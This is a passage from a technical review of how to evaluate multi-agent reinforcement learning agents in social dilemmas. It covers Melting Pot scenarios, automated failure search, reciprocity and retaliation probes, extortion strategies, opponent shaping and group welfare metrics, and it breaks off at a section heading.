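Writing scripts for dozens of different co-players would take a long time, so Leibo and colleagues trained most of them with reinforcement learning. The designer decides how a co-player should behave and then invents a reward that produces this behaviour. Because the designer can reward any event in the game, producing a co-player is easier than solving the task set for the tested agents. In one version of Commons Harvest, two players must guard a room together. To create a trustworthy partner for this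 game, Leibo and colleagues penalised the co-player for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. It learned to guard one entrance and to pick apples only on its own side. Although the co-player had no general understanding of trust, an agent that had one could work with it.

Some behaviours are too complicated to train with a single reward, so the designer trains one network to perform several simple behaviours on request and writes a short script to switch between them. For example, one co-player in Cleanup cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

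The co-players also have to cope with agents they have never met, or the test would measure the co-players' confusion. They therefore train with a varied group that includes some agents likely to resemble the tested ones. Finally, the designers watch each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes with other co-players and reject it if it does not behave as intended. This check can miss rare faults. A co-player that misbehaves in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of passing 10 episodes and a 21% chance of passing 30.

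### Reference agents and their limits

Leibo and colleagues call agents trained directly in a scenario "exploiters". Exploiters are meant to show roughly how high a return is possible, and most do. A tester can conclude little from a score of 0.54 without knowing that some agent could do much better with the same unfamiliar co-players.

Exploiters' scores are a poor estimate of the best achievable score when a scenario is hard to learn from scratch. In one scenario of a team game about holding a hill, the exploiter averaged −990.4 points, the same as the random agent, while agents trained by self-play with an algorithm called V-MPO averaged −3.2. The self-play agents had trained against opponents that improved at the same pace as they did, whereas the exploiter faced strong opponents from the start. Exploiters also fail where success requires cooperation, because each one maximises only its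 own return. In a Cleanup scenario with three free riders, the exploiters earned nothing. The best agents in that scenario averaged 28.4 points and so received a perfect score of 1, although they had averaged 188.6 in training.

A random agent that does very badly distorts normalised scores in a different way, by making weak agents look strong. Suppose the random agent averages −200, the tested agent 0 and the best agent 10. The tested agent then scores 200/210, or 0.95, despite an average return of 0. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, found this in the Coin Game, where every algorithm appeared to do well although none had learned to cooperate. Reports should therefore give raw returns alongside normalised ones. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a reanalysis of the later Melting Pot contest, uses the 2022 agents as a fixed scale, so its scores can go above 1 or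 below 0.

### Did selfish strangers exploit the group-minded agents?

The 2021 experiments compared A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, each in two versions. The selfish version learned from its own reward, and the prosocial version learned from the average reward of everyone in its training group. V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. The selfish versions did better overall than the prosocial ones, but results differed greatly between games. The table gives the average return per tested agent for the two versions of V-MPO in three social dilemmas.

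| Situation | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma**, with training group | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Six tested agents and two cooperators | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| Six tested agents and two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| **Cleanup**, with training group | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four tested agents and three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| **Commons Harvest**, with training group | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Fourteen tested agents and two greedy strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
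| Ten tested agents and six greedy strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prosocial agents earned far more than the selfish ones in training, but slightly less when two defectors joined. The prosocial agents' return fell from 18.6 to 13.8 when two cooperative strangers joined, and to 6.2 when defectors replaced those strangers, so defection accounts for only part of the fall. The drop from 13.8 to 6.2 is better evidence of exploitation because the map, the tested agents and the number of strangers stayed the same.

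The greedy strangers in Commons Harvest picked apples without leaving enough to regrow, and they shot other players. Two of them eliminated most of the prosocial agents' advantage, and six eliminated all of it. In Cleanup, the prosocial agents lost 85% of their return to free riders but still did better than the selfish agents, who got no apples.

The selfish agents' failure in Cleanup also affected how they behaved as visitors. When three selfish A3C agents joined four strangers who cleaned the river and hardly ate, they averaged 91.5 apples each. Prosocial A3C agents averaged 380.3 and the exploiters 722.6. The selfish agents took so few because their return in training had been 0.0 and they had no practice at picking apples, not out of consideration for the others.

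Leibo and colleagues say that prosocial agents learned only cooperative strategies in self-play and so became exploitable by defectors. This explanation poorly fits Stag Hunt, which they give as an example. A player who hunts hare gets 2 points whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing directly from a partner who hunts stag. Prosocial OPRE agents also did worse than selfish ones when they joined seven unfamiliar players who all hunted stag (16.4 versus 34.1). Those players were cooperating, so the prosocial agents must have had some other difficulty with unfamiliar players. One possible cause is what Leibo and colleagues call the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent that shares everyone's reward may learn to leave the work to others.

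Each algorithm had only one training run per substrate in 2021, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### From version 2.0 to 2026

Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and trained every algorithm three times. The ranking changed, and an improved version of A3C, renamed ACB, came first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers think the main reason for the change was a component that rescales rewards, which only V-MPO had in 2021. If so, the original ranking partly reflected which algorithms had that component.

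The prosocial versions again did worse on average. They did best in Cleanup and two versions of Commons Harvest, and this time also in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The cause of the reversal in Stag Hunt is unclear because the scenarios and the training set-up had also changed. In the cooking games, most results were close to random, and in one set of scenarios the random agent scored highest. The unfamiliar co-players in those scenarios could cook well alone, and the trained agents got in their way, while the random agent did not.

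These results are four years old, and newer work has not produced a comparable ranking across the whole suite. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested a method that predicts a partner's intentions, and it came first among the methods compared in a two-player version of Coop Mining, a Melting Pot game. The partners were three of the suite's co-players, which the tested agents had not encountered in training. Players in this game can mine iron alone or earn more by mining gold together, so the result is evidence of better coordination but doesn't show whether the agents would exploit a partner if they could.

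*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) describes a harder test, in which agents train on five Melting Pot games and are tested on a sixth. Both the rules and the co-players change, so a low score is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) extends the split between substrate and background population to language-model agents.

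The computing power required is one obstacle to repeating the full benchmark. Guo and colleagues, who built SocialJax, report that training in Melting Pot can require more than 1,000 processors and that the code for its original algorithms is not public. Training in SocialJax is at least 50 times faster on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics card. A tester could use that speed to train several background populations, or to repeat each training run often enough to tell a real difference from luck. Scores from the two suites are not interchangeable, though, because SocialJax has different maps and its agents see a grid of numbers instead of an image.

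### Searching for failures automatically

Hand-built scenarios contain only the situations a designer thought of. Software testers often use automated search instead, and two papers from 2026 apply it to teams of trained agents. Both keep the team together and look for situations where it fails.

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) tested Q-learning agents that had trained on a shared reward. Because the agents share a reward, their estimates of how well an episode will go should be roughly the same. If one agent's best estimate from a starting position is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them is badly wrong. Their method, DisQ, adds up these differences over all pairs of agents and runs the episode only if the total is above the 90th percentile of 25 trial episodes. This check takes almost no time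 because it doesn't require running the episode.

They combined DisQ with random starting positions and with a genetic search, which repeatedly mixes and slightly alters the positions that gave the worst results. An episode counted as a failure if its return was among the lowest 5% in random testing. The clearest improvement came in a game where one agent knows the destination but can only speak and the other can only move. With agents that had trained separate networks, the results were:

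| Method | Episodes played | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5.0% |
| Random with DisQ | 4,310 | 491 | 11.4% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 10.8% |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 22.7% |

DisQ does not always help. In a game where three agents with a shared network spread out to cover three landmarks, genetic search alone triggered failures at a rate of 20.7%, but adding DisQ cut the rate to 5.9%. In a zombie-fighting game, DisQ made no useful difference. When agents in that game shared a network, 85% of failures involved no large disagreement at any point in the episode.

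A disagreement between agents' estimates also may not explain the failure it helps to find. In one example, two agents' estimates of the return differed by 4.5 points, enough to trigger a test. Both expected around −40, but the team got −83. Both estimates were about 43 points too high, an error much larger than the gap between them. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that testers can't tell from a low return whether the agents coordinated poorly or one of them played poorly.

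*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for episodes in which teammates end up with very unequal rewards. It measures equality with Jain's index, (Σxᵢ)² / (N Σxᵢ²), where xᵢ is agent i's return and N is the number of agents. The index equals 1 when all returns are the same and 1/N when one agent gets everything. If three agents earn 6, 6 and 0, the index is 144/216, or 0.67, the threshold for a failure in the paper's foraging game.

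FairTest takes recorded episodes and either changes the agents' positions and speeds partway through and lets the team play on, or joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another where the situations are similar. A model trained on earlier episodes predicts which variants will be unfair, and the search concentrates on those and on moments when the agents were nearly undecided between actions. In a game where three predators chase one prey, FairTest found an average of 4,523 unfair episodes per run with independently trained agents, compared with 883 for random testing. Without the step that selects promising candidates, it found 1,046.

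The comparison probably overstates FairTest's advantage. Every method had a stated budget of 18,000 episodes per run, yet FairTest found 20,592 failures in the foraging game, more than the budget allows. It also plays 7,500 candidate episodes at the start of each of its three rounds, which appear not to count toward the budget. Including them would bring its total to at least 40,500 episodes. In that many episodes, random testing at its measured rate would find about 2,000 unfair predator episodes, so FairTest would still have found twice as many. In the landmark game with independently trained agents, however, the strongest rival method would find about 1,230 failures, slightly more than FairTest's 1,127.

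An episode can also be unfair without any agent exploiting another. A predator that falls behind in the chase gets a low return, but its teammates don't benefit from its slowness. Both methods test a team with its usual members, so neither shows how the agents treat unfamiliar co-players.

Testers can also search over co-players, as they do when they measure exploitability. Within a hand-built scenario, they can search over starting positions, for example to find where on the map two defectors do the most damage to a cooperative group. They need to rerun any failure this search finds several times from the same start with new chance events. In the two-agent landmark game, the agents' starting positions explained only 7% of the variation in returns, so a single bad episode may be bad luck. Testers can't use the failure rate during a search to estimate how often the agents would fail in ordinary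 use, because the search deliberately looks for the worst cases.

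## Testing for reciprocity, retaliation and extortion

Agents that respond differently to a co-player's behaviour can earn the same average return. Suppose three agents play a long Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4) against a co-player that cooperates with probability 0.5 in each round. The first agent also chooses at random, so it ignores what the co-player does. The second plays tit-for-tat, so it responds to cooperation with cooperation. The third does the opposite of the co-player's last move, so it responds to cooperation with defection. In all three games, each player cooperates in about half the rounds and averages about 2 points per round.

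A tester can tell these agents apart by measuring how often each one cooperates after its co-player cooperates and, separately, after its co-player defects. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call the first rate reciprocity, p, and the second forgiveness, q. The difference, r = p − q, is the degree of reciprocity. It is 0 for the coin-tosser, 1 for tit-for-tat and −1 for the third agent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the same two rates to sort language models into types, including one for models that cooperate more after a defection. The first round has no history, so *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts initial cooperation separately.

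The degree of reciprocity also determines whether a selfish partner can gain by cooperating. Wolfe and Plotkin use a game in which a cooperator gives up c points to give the other player b points. The payoffs above fit this game with c = 1 and b = 3, plus 1 point that each player gets regardless. In a long game, each time the partner cooperates it loses 1 point and gets back 3r points on average, so it gains by cooperating if r is above c/b, or one third. An agent that always returns cooperation can therefore forgive almost two thirds of defections and still give its partner a reason to cooperate.

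### A timed probe

A timed probe tests for retaliation and forgiveness by pairing the agent with a co-player that cooperates for a while, defects for a while and then returns to cooperation, whatever the agent does. A tester cannot learn about either from a co-player that always cooperates. In the following invented record, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 5–8 | Rounds 9–12 | Agent's points | Co-player's points |
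|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Co-player's script** | CCCC | DDDD | CCCC | | |
| Agent A | CCCC | CDDD | DCCC | 28 | 28 |
| Agent B | CCCC | CCCC | CCCC | 24 | 40 |
| Agent C | CCCC | CDDD | DDDD | 31 | 19 |
| Agent D | DDDD | DDDD | DDDD | 36 | 4 |

Agent A starts by cooperating, protects itself one round after the co-player's first defection, and forgives one round after the co-player cooperates again. Agent B never protects itself, agent C protects itself but does not forgive, and agent D defects in every round. Agent D scores highest because the scripted co-player never retaliates, so the tester should judge the agents by their moves rather than their points.

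Agent C may have made its last four moves because it still distrusts the co-player, or because it noticed that defecting against this co-player has no consequences. To distinguish between these explanations, the tester can repeat the probe with a co-player that plays tit-for-tat from round 9, starting with cooperation. An agent that was only taking advantage of the script has a reason to cooperate again, while one that never forgives will keep defecting. The tester also needs a control session without the defecting phase, since an agent might start defecting in round 6 for an unrelated reason.

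Retaliation is harder to distinguish from self-interest in games with graded choices. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a test of a language-model agent in a game where each player chooses a quantity and lower quantities are more cooperative. When the experimenters raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the agent chose 5.0. The paper calls this retaliation, but under its profit formula the most profitable reply was 4.69, so the agent chose only slightly more than was best for itself. The evidence of forgiveness is stronger, because when the opponent dropped to 2.5, the agent chose 3.75 even though 6.25 would have been most profitable.

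Forgiveness can also depend on whether agents can communicate. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), a language-model agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection with a probability of 0.09 when the players were silent and 0.22 when they could exchange messages. Some defections in that game were accidental, and messages could help a partner recognise them.

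In Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues include ready-made partners for these tests. One cooperates for a while and then defects. Another defects until the agent punishes it, then switches to tit-for-tat. Others stop cooperating for good after one or two defections, so an agent that defects as an experiment can earn less reward for the rest of the episode. The suite's standard score averages over these interactions, so the tester also has to keep a record of the moves.

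### Two early designs for reciprocal agents

In environments without an explicit "cooperate" action, a reciprocal agent first has to decide whether its partner has defected. Lerer and Peysakhovich solved this problem in 2017 by measuring what the partner gained. They wanted an agent that starts by cooperating, responds to exploitation and later returns to cooperation.

One method first trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards and a defecting policy on each player's own reward. During a game, the agent follows the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's actions, it simulates the game forward many times from that action and many times from the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's gain from deviating. When the accumulated gains pass a threshold, the agent defects for k steps and then cooperates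 again. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times the gain, where α is above 1. For example, if the partner has gained 3 points, α is 2 and the partner loses 0.5 points per step of defection, the agent defects for 13 steps.

Unlike tit-for-tat, this agent returns to cooperation after a punishment even if its partner defected during it, so two copies cannot get stuck taking turns to defect. But a persistent defector can exploit it again after every punishment.

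Lerer and Peysakhovich compared four strategies in the Coin Game. One of them, "Grim", starts by cooperating but defects permanently once its partner takes any action that the cooperative policy would not have taken.

| Strategy | Points with a copy of itself | Points against a defector, relative to two defectors | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
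| Always defecting | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Their agent | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only their agent made cooperating more rewarding for its partner than defecting. Two cooperative players can go about the same task in different ways, and Grim treated every difference as a defection, so it behaved almost exactly like a defector. The same pattern appeared in a version of the video game Pong in which a player lost 2 points whenever the other scored one. None of the three measures tests forgiveness separately, although the 63 points suggest that their agent recovered after mistaking cooperation for defection.

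In the Coin Game, a new learner trained against their agent learned to cooperate with it, whereas one trained against an always-cooperative partner did not. The first learner and the agent each earned more than they would have if both had defected. However, the design needs a simulator of the game during play and assumes that both players agree on what counts as cooperation.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, instead had the agent estimate how cooperative its partner was. They trained a neural network on recorded games by cooperative and defecting players to estimate the degree of cooperation from a short sequence of recent images. The agent then mixed its own cooperative and defecting policies to be slightly more cooperative than this estimate. The small increase lets two defecting agents gradually return to cooperation without either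 risking much. In Gathering and in a fruit-collecting game, pairs of these agents reached full cooperation even when both started by defecting.

Wang and colleagues also ran an early timed probe, in which the opponent switched between cooperation and defection on a fixed schedule. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. These are modest standards, because such an opponent never punishes defection and the agent might have earned more by always defecting.

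The agent's estimates became less accurate when the opponent switched quickly. In Gathering, each new estimate had a weight of only 0.02, so even with perfect estimates and no bonus, the agent would need about 35 updates to halve its level of cooperation after a betrayal. After 10 steps, it would still be at 82% of its starting level. A tester who used a defecting phase that short could mistake this agent for one that never protects itself, so each phase of a probe should last longer than the slowest reaction the tester wants to detect.

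### Extortion

An agent can reciprocate and still take most of the benefit. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the other does. If the mutual-defection payoff is P, an extortionate strategy enforces

(own average − P) = χ × (partner's average − P),

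where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1.

With the payoffs used here, their formulas give a strategy for χ = 3 that cooperates with probability 0.6 after the partner cooperates and never after it defects. Over a long game, if the partner cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 0.6y. On average, the partner receives 3 × 0.6y per round and gives up y, so it gains 0.8y. The extortioner receives 3y and gives up 0.6y, so it gains 2.4y, three times as much.

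The next table gives the tested agent's average payoff first and its partner's second.

| Partner cooperates in | Tit-for-tat | Extortioner | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Half the rounds | 2 and 2 | 2.2 and 1.4 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| All rounds | 3 and 3 | 3.4 and 1.8 | 4 and 0 |

The partner's payoff distinguishes extortion from plain exploitation. A partner gains by cooperating more with an extortioner, even though it gets less than an equal share. It loses by cooperating more with an agent that always defects. A tester can therefore look for extortion by pairing a frozen agent with partners that cooperate at different fixed rates and comparing the partners' payoffs. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the formal definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship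 between the agent's cooperation probabilities, so the agent will match it only approximately.

Fixed co-players can reveal an extortionate policy, but they give an agent no reason to learn one. An extortioner earns 3.4 points against a partner that always cooperates, but it could earn 4 by defecting. Against a partner that always defects, no policy can earn more than 1 point. Extortion is advantageous only when the partner adapts and starts cooperating because that raises its own score, which increases the extortioner's score from 1 point to 3.4.

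Press and Dyson simulated this with T = 5 and an extortion factor of 5. The partner repeatedly made small changes to its strategy that increased its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, it ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points per round, while the extortioner scored 3.94. They also proved that the partner gains no advantage from remembering more of the game than the extortioner does. The partner can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, but this helps it only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response.

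Two extortioners do badly together because each demands the larger share of any gain, so neither gains anything (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013, *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*). In the example, each returns only 60% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both get 1 point per round.

People can give in to extortion too. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, an extortionate program did better than a generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

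### Shaping how a partner learns

Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent learns to influence its partner's learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an early method for this. A naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, but a LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step, and changes its own policy in the direction that would raise its return after that step.

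The agent's policy has parameters θ₁ and its partner's has parameters θ₂, and their expected returns are V₁ and V₂. The naive learner updates θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA updates θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂) is the partner's expected learning step. LOLA's update therefore has an extra term, the effect of the partner's policy on the agent's return multiplied by the effect of the agent's policy on the partner's learning step.

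The extortion example can be reduced to two numbers to show the difference. The agent cooperates with probability r after its partner cooperates and never after it defects, and the partner cooperates in a share y of rounds. Their average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 + (3 − r)y and V₂ = 1 + (3r − 1)y.

If r and y are both 0.5, the slope of V₁ with respect to r is −y = −0.5, so a naive learner reduces r and reciprocates less. LOLA adds a term for how r affects the agent's score through the partner's next learning step. That step is η(3r − 1), which grows by 3η for each unit of r, and each unit of y is worth 3 − r = 2.5 points to the agent. With η at 0.1, the extra term is 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, and the total slope is −0.5 + 0.75 = +0.25. The LOLA agent increases r because reciprocating more now will teach its partner to cooperate.

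Foerster and colleagues tested learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins of either colour. The share dropped to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour instead of reading it directly.

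When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent's average reward was −1.28 and the naive learner's was −1.54. The naive learner did better than it would have with another naive learner (−1.99), but worse than its partner and worse than under mutual cooperation. Whether LOLA helped or exploited the naive learner therefore depends on which of these baselines is used.

LOLA assumes its partner is a naive learner, which is wrong for any other kind of partner, including another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes this as an inconsistency. The mistaken assumption also makes cooperation between LOLA agents somewhat puzzling, since each is trying to shape a naive learner and its partner isn't one.

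Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation. They trained agents that could watch a partner learn over many successive games. These agents learned to extort naive learners. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate, so both became cooperators. LOLA combines training against naive learners with training against other learning-aware agents, as long as it looks only a few learning steps ahead, because the naive learner it imagines then still resembles its real partner. When LOLA agents looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both did poorly.

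### The 2026 experiments on inferring who the co-player is

Those methods need either a model of the partner's learning or a fixed division between fast and slow learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents could learn to cooperate without either if they trained with a varied enough pool of co-players.

The game was a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, S = −1 and T = 2. Each learning agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a randomly generated player. A random player had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents remembered the whole game so far but were not told which kind of co-player they were facing.

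Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. A2C, a standard method, makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. Their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the rest of the game, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, then favours actions that lead to higher returns. Both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learning agents, on average over ten training runs.

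The researchers then reproduced the process in separate stages:

1. **Adapting.** They trained an agent only against random players. It learned to work out its co-player's strategy during a game and to switch to the best reply. It did this "in context", by responding to the history of the game while its network stayed the same.
2. **Extorting.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to behave in a way that led the frozen one to cooperate on unfair terms.
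3. **Cooperating.** They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced the change until they cooperated.

The frozen agent in the second stage could no longer learn in the usual sense, but it could still be extorted because it adapted within each game. Freezing a tested agent therefore does not protect it, and an exploitability test can show how vulnerable it is.

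Extortion worked better with A2C than with PPI. The A2C extortioner scored about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. The PPI extortioner scored only about 0.9, which was more than its partner but slightly less than it would have scored under mutual cooperation. However, the third stage was less stable with A2C. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection.

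Two further experiments each removed part of the training set-up, and both led to mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only with other learning agents. In the other, they trained with the mixed pool but were told at the start of each game whether they faced a learning agent or a random player and, if it was a random player, its exact probabilities.

The second result is more informative because the agents still met the same variety of co-players. An agent that is told which kind of co-player it faces can learn separate ways of playing against random players and learning agents, so learning to adapt to the first group need not affect how it treats the second. Without labels, it has to start every game in the same way and adapt as it goes, which exposes it to extortion by other learners. The first experiment is slightly harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced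 the games between random players that the network was pretrained on.

The agents were not cooperative with everyone. Partway through training, they defected heavily once they had identified a random player that did not reciprocate.

### What to vary in a test

| Vary | Compare | What a difference supports |
|---|---|---|
| Co-player's memory | A co-player that reciprocates with a replay of its moves from an earlier game | The agent responds to the consequences of its actions, not just to how often the co-player cooperates |
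| Co-player's learning | A co-player that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it | The agent influences how its partner learns |
| Length | Short games with long ones | Retaliation, forgiveness or shaping takes time to appear |
| Ending | A known final round with a random one | Cooperation depends on expecting future rounds |

A change in the partner's learning is evidence of extortion only if the partner also becomes more cooperative and the agent takes the larger share of the gains. A result with one learning partner may not hold for a faster or slower one. In simulations of 2,500 selfish learners, Wolfe and Plotkin found that everyone ended up defecting when all learned at the same rate, but the population settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat when the rates varied.

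Short tests can miss both shaping and the exploitation that can follow it. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents that kept a naive partner's defection low early in a series of games and exploited the partner towards the end. A tester who stopped halfway would have recorded mostly cooperation.

A known ending gives even a reciprocal agent a reason to defect. In the last round, a player can defect without facing retaliation later. If both players will defect then anyway, defecting in the second-to-last round can't make the last round worse, and the same argument works back to the start. This is why Hilbe and colleagues describe mutual defection as the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known. In practice, a known ending may change behavior only near the end. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the best policy against unforgiving partners in Melting Pot's 1,000-step Prisoner's Dilemma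 is probably to cooperate until there is no time left for retaliation.

To test whether an agent's cooperation depends on how it expects its partner to respond, the tester can compare games of exactly 100 rounds with games that have a 1% chance of ending after each round, which also last 100 rounds on average. The agent needs to have trained under both rules or been told which one applies, or it will repeat the behavior it has already learned. If it defects only near a known end, its earlier cooperation probably depended on what it expected its partner to do next. Weis and colleagues used a fixed 100 rounds and assumed that their small networks would treat the game as endless, so their results don't show whether an agent that can count the rounds would cooperate until the last one.

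## Measuring behaviour and finding its cause

Testers usually start by calculating return from the log of moves and rewards, but opposite failures can produce the same return. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to control ten agents in a version of Cleanup where agents lose 1 point for cleaning the river. A group that cleaned too little ran short of apples, and a group that cleaned too much lost points unnecessarily, but both could earn the same total.

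### What to record besides return

| Record | Orchard games | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts | Shots, hits and the time each victim spends out of the game | Fines and the points they cost |
| Resource use | Apples picked, and how many were the last in their patch | Apples eaten |
| Contributions | Apples left alone where few remained | Waste cleaned |
| Co-player's loss | Its return beside a harmless agent, minus its return beside the tested agent | The same |

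The tester should keep these records for each agent separately. Hughes and colleagues counted the waste that agents removed in Cleanup. In groups of five agents that lost reward whenever they earned more than the others, two consistently cleaned a lot, and a group total would not show which two.

Researchers who measure restraint also need to measure skill. Guo and colleagues found that SocialJax's cooperation measure for Commons Harvest stays high even when agents collect no apples.

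Counts of harmful acts should be divided by the number of opportunities to commit them. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) defines an opportunity to punish as a moment when another agent is within range of the punishment beam. Suppose one agent fires 20 times in 100 such moments and another fires 10 times in 20. The first agent fires more often in total, but it fires in only a fifth of its opportunities, while the second fires in half.

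### One beam, several uses

Leibo and colleagues measured defection in Gathering by how often agents fired, since the only reason to fire in that game is to have the apples to oneself. The same act can have a very different effect in other games.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained 12 agents in an orchard that works much like Commons Harvest. Agents can fire a beam that removes any player it hits for 25 steps. They first became so good at picking apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode, and collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. Then they learned to shoot each other. With some players always out of the game, the apples survived, and the group's total rose slightly above its original level. In a separate experiment without the beam,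 the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

A tester who measured cooperation by counting shots would have reported that it was falling just as the group began to do better. The shooting was still selfish, because each agent learned only from the apples it collected itself, and the benefit to the group was a side effect.

Agents can also use a beam to punish each other. In Commons Harvest, Hughes and colleagues trained one agent to avoid earning less than the other four. It used the beam to fine players who picked too many apples. The apples lasted, but the fines took away a large share of the group's reward. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), by contrast, agents did better when they could not zap each other, settling more firmly on one type of berry.

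The events around each hit give some evidence of its purpose:

| Possible purpose | Just before the hit | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The target was harmless | The shooter picks apples the target could have reached |
| Defence | The target had fired at the shooter | The shooter goes back to picking |
| Punishment | The target had taken a patch's last apples | The target picks less, and the shooter gains nothing at once |
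| None (accident) | The shooter was also firing at empty ground | No regular pattern |

These patterns can mislead, because an agent that fires first at a harmless target may have learned to expect an attack.

### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures of how a whole group fares, and later studies of social dilemmas often use them. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where agent i has return Rᵢ, the measures are:

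- Efficiency, U = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T, is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality, E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), compares every pair of returns. It is 1 when all returns are the same.
- Sustainability, S = (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, is the average time at which agents collect rewards, where tᵢ is the average step on which agent i receives a positive reward.
- Peace, P = (NT − Σᵢ dᵢ) / T, is the average number of agents in the game, where dᵢ is the number of steps agent i spends removed from it.

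The tester averages each measure over many episodes. (The paper's text describes efficiency as an average over players, but its formula divides by the number of steps, so anyone comparing figures from two studies should check which version each one used.)

Suppose two agents earn 10 points each in one episode, and 19 and 1 in another. The total is 20 both times, so efficiency is the same. Equality is 1 in the first episode. In the second, the double sum counts the difference of 18 twice, which gives 36, and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 20 = 80, so equality is 1 − 36/80 = 0.55. If no return is negative, the minimum equality is 1/N, which occurs when one agent gets everything. The minimum is therefore 0.5 for two agents, close to the 0.55 here, but 0.1 for ten, which makes equality scores from groups of different sizes hard to compare.

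Differences like this occur in practice. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes an automated researcher that improved the way language models wrote programs for Cleanup. With one model, optimising for the group's total gave an efficiency of 3.20 and an equality of 0.55. Optimising for the worst-off agent's return gave 3.16 and 0.98, a much fairer result with a total about 1% lower.

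Sustainability depends on when rewards arrive but not on how many there are. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the simple Q-learner used as a baseline had a sustainability of 508 in Gathering, slightly above the 503 of the best programs, but collected only about a sixth as much reward. Peace has a similar weakness, because agents that cannot aim score as high as agents that choose not to fire.

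### When returns are negative

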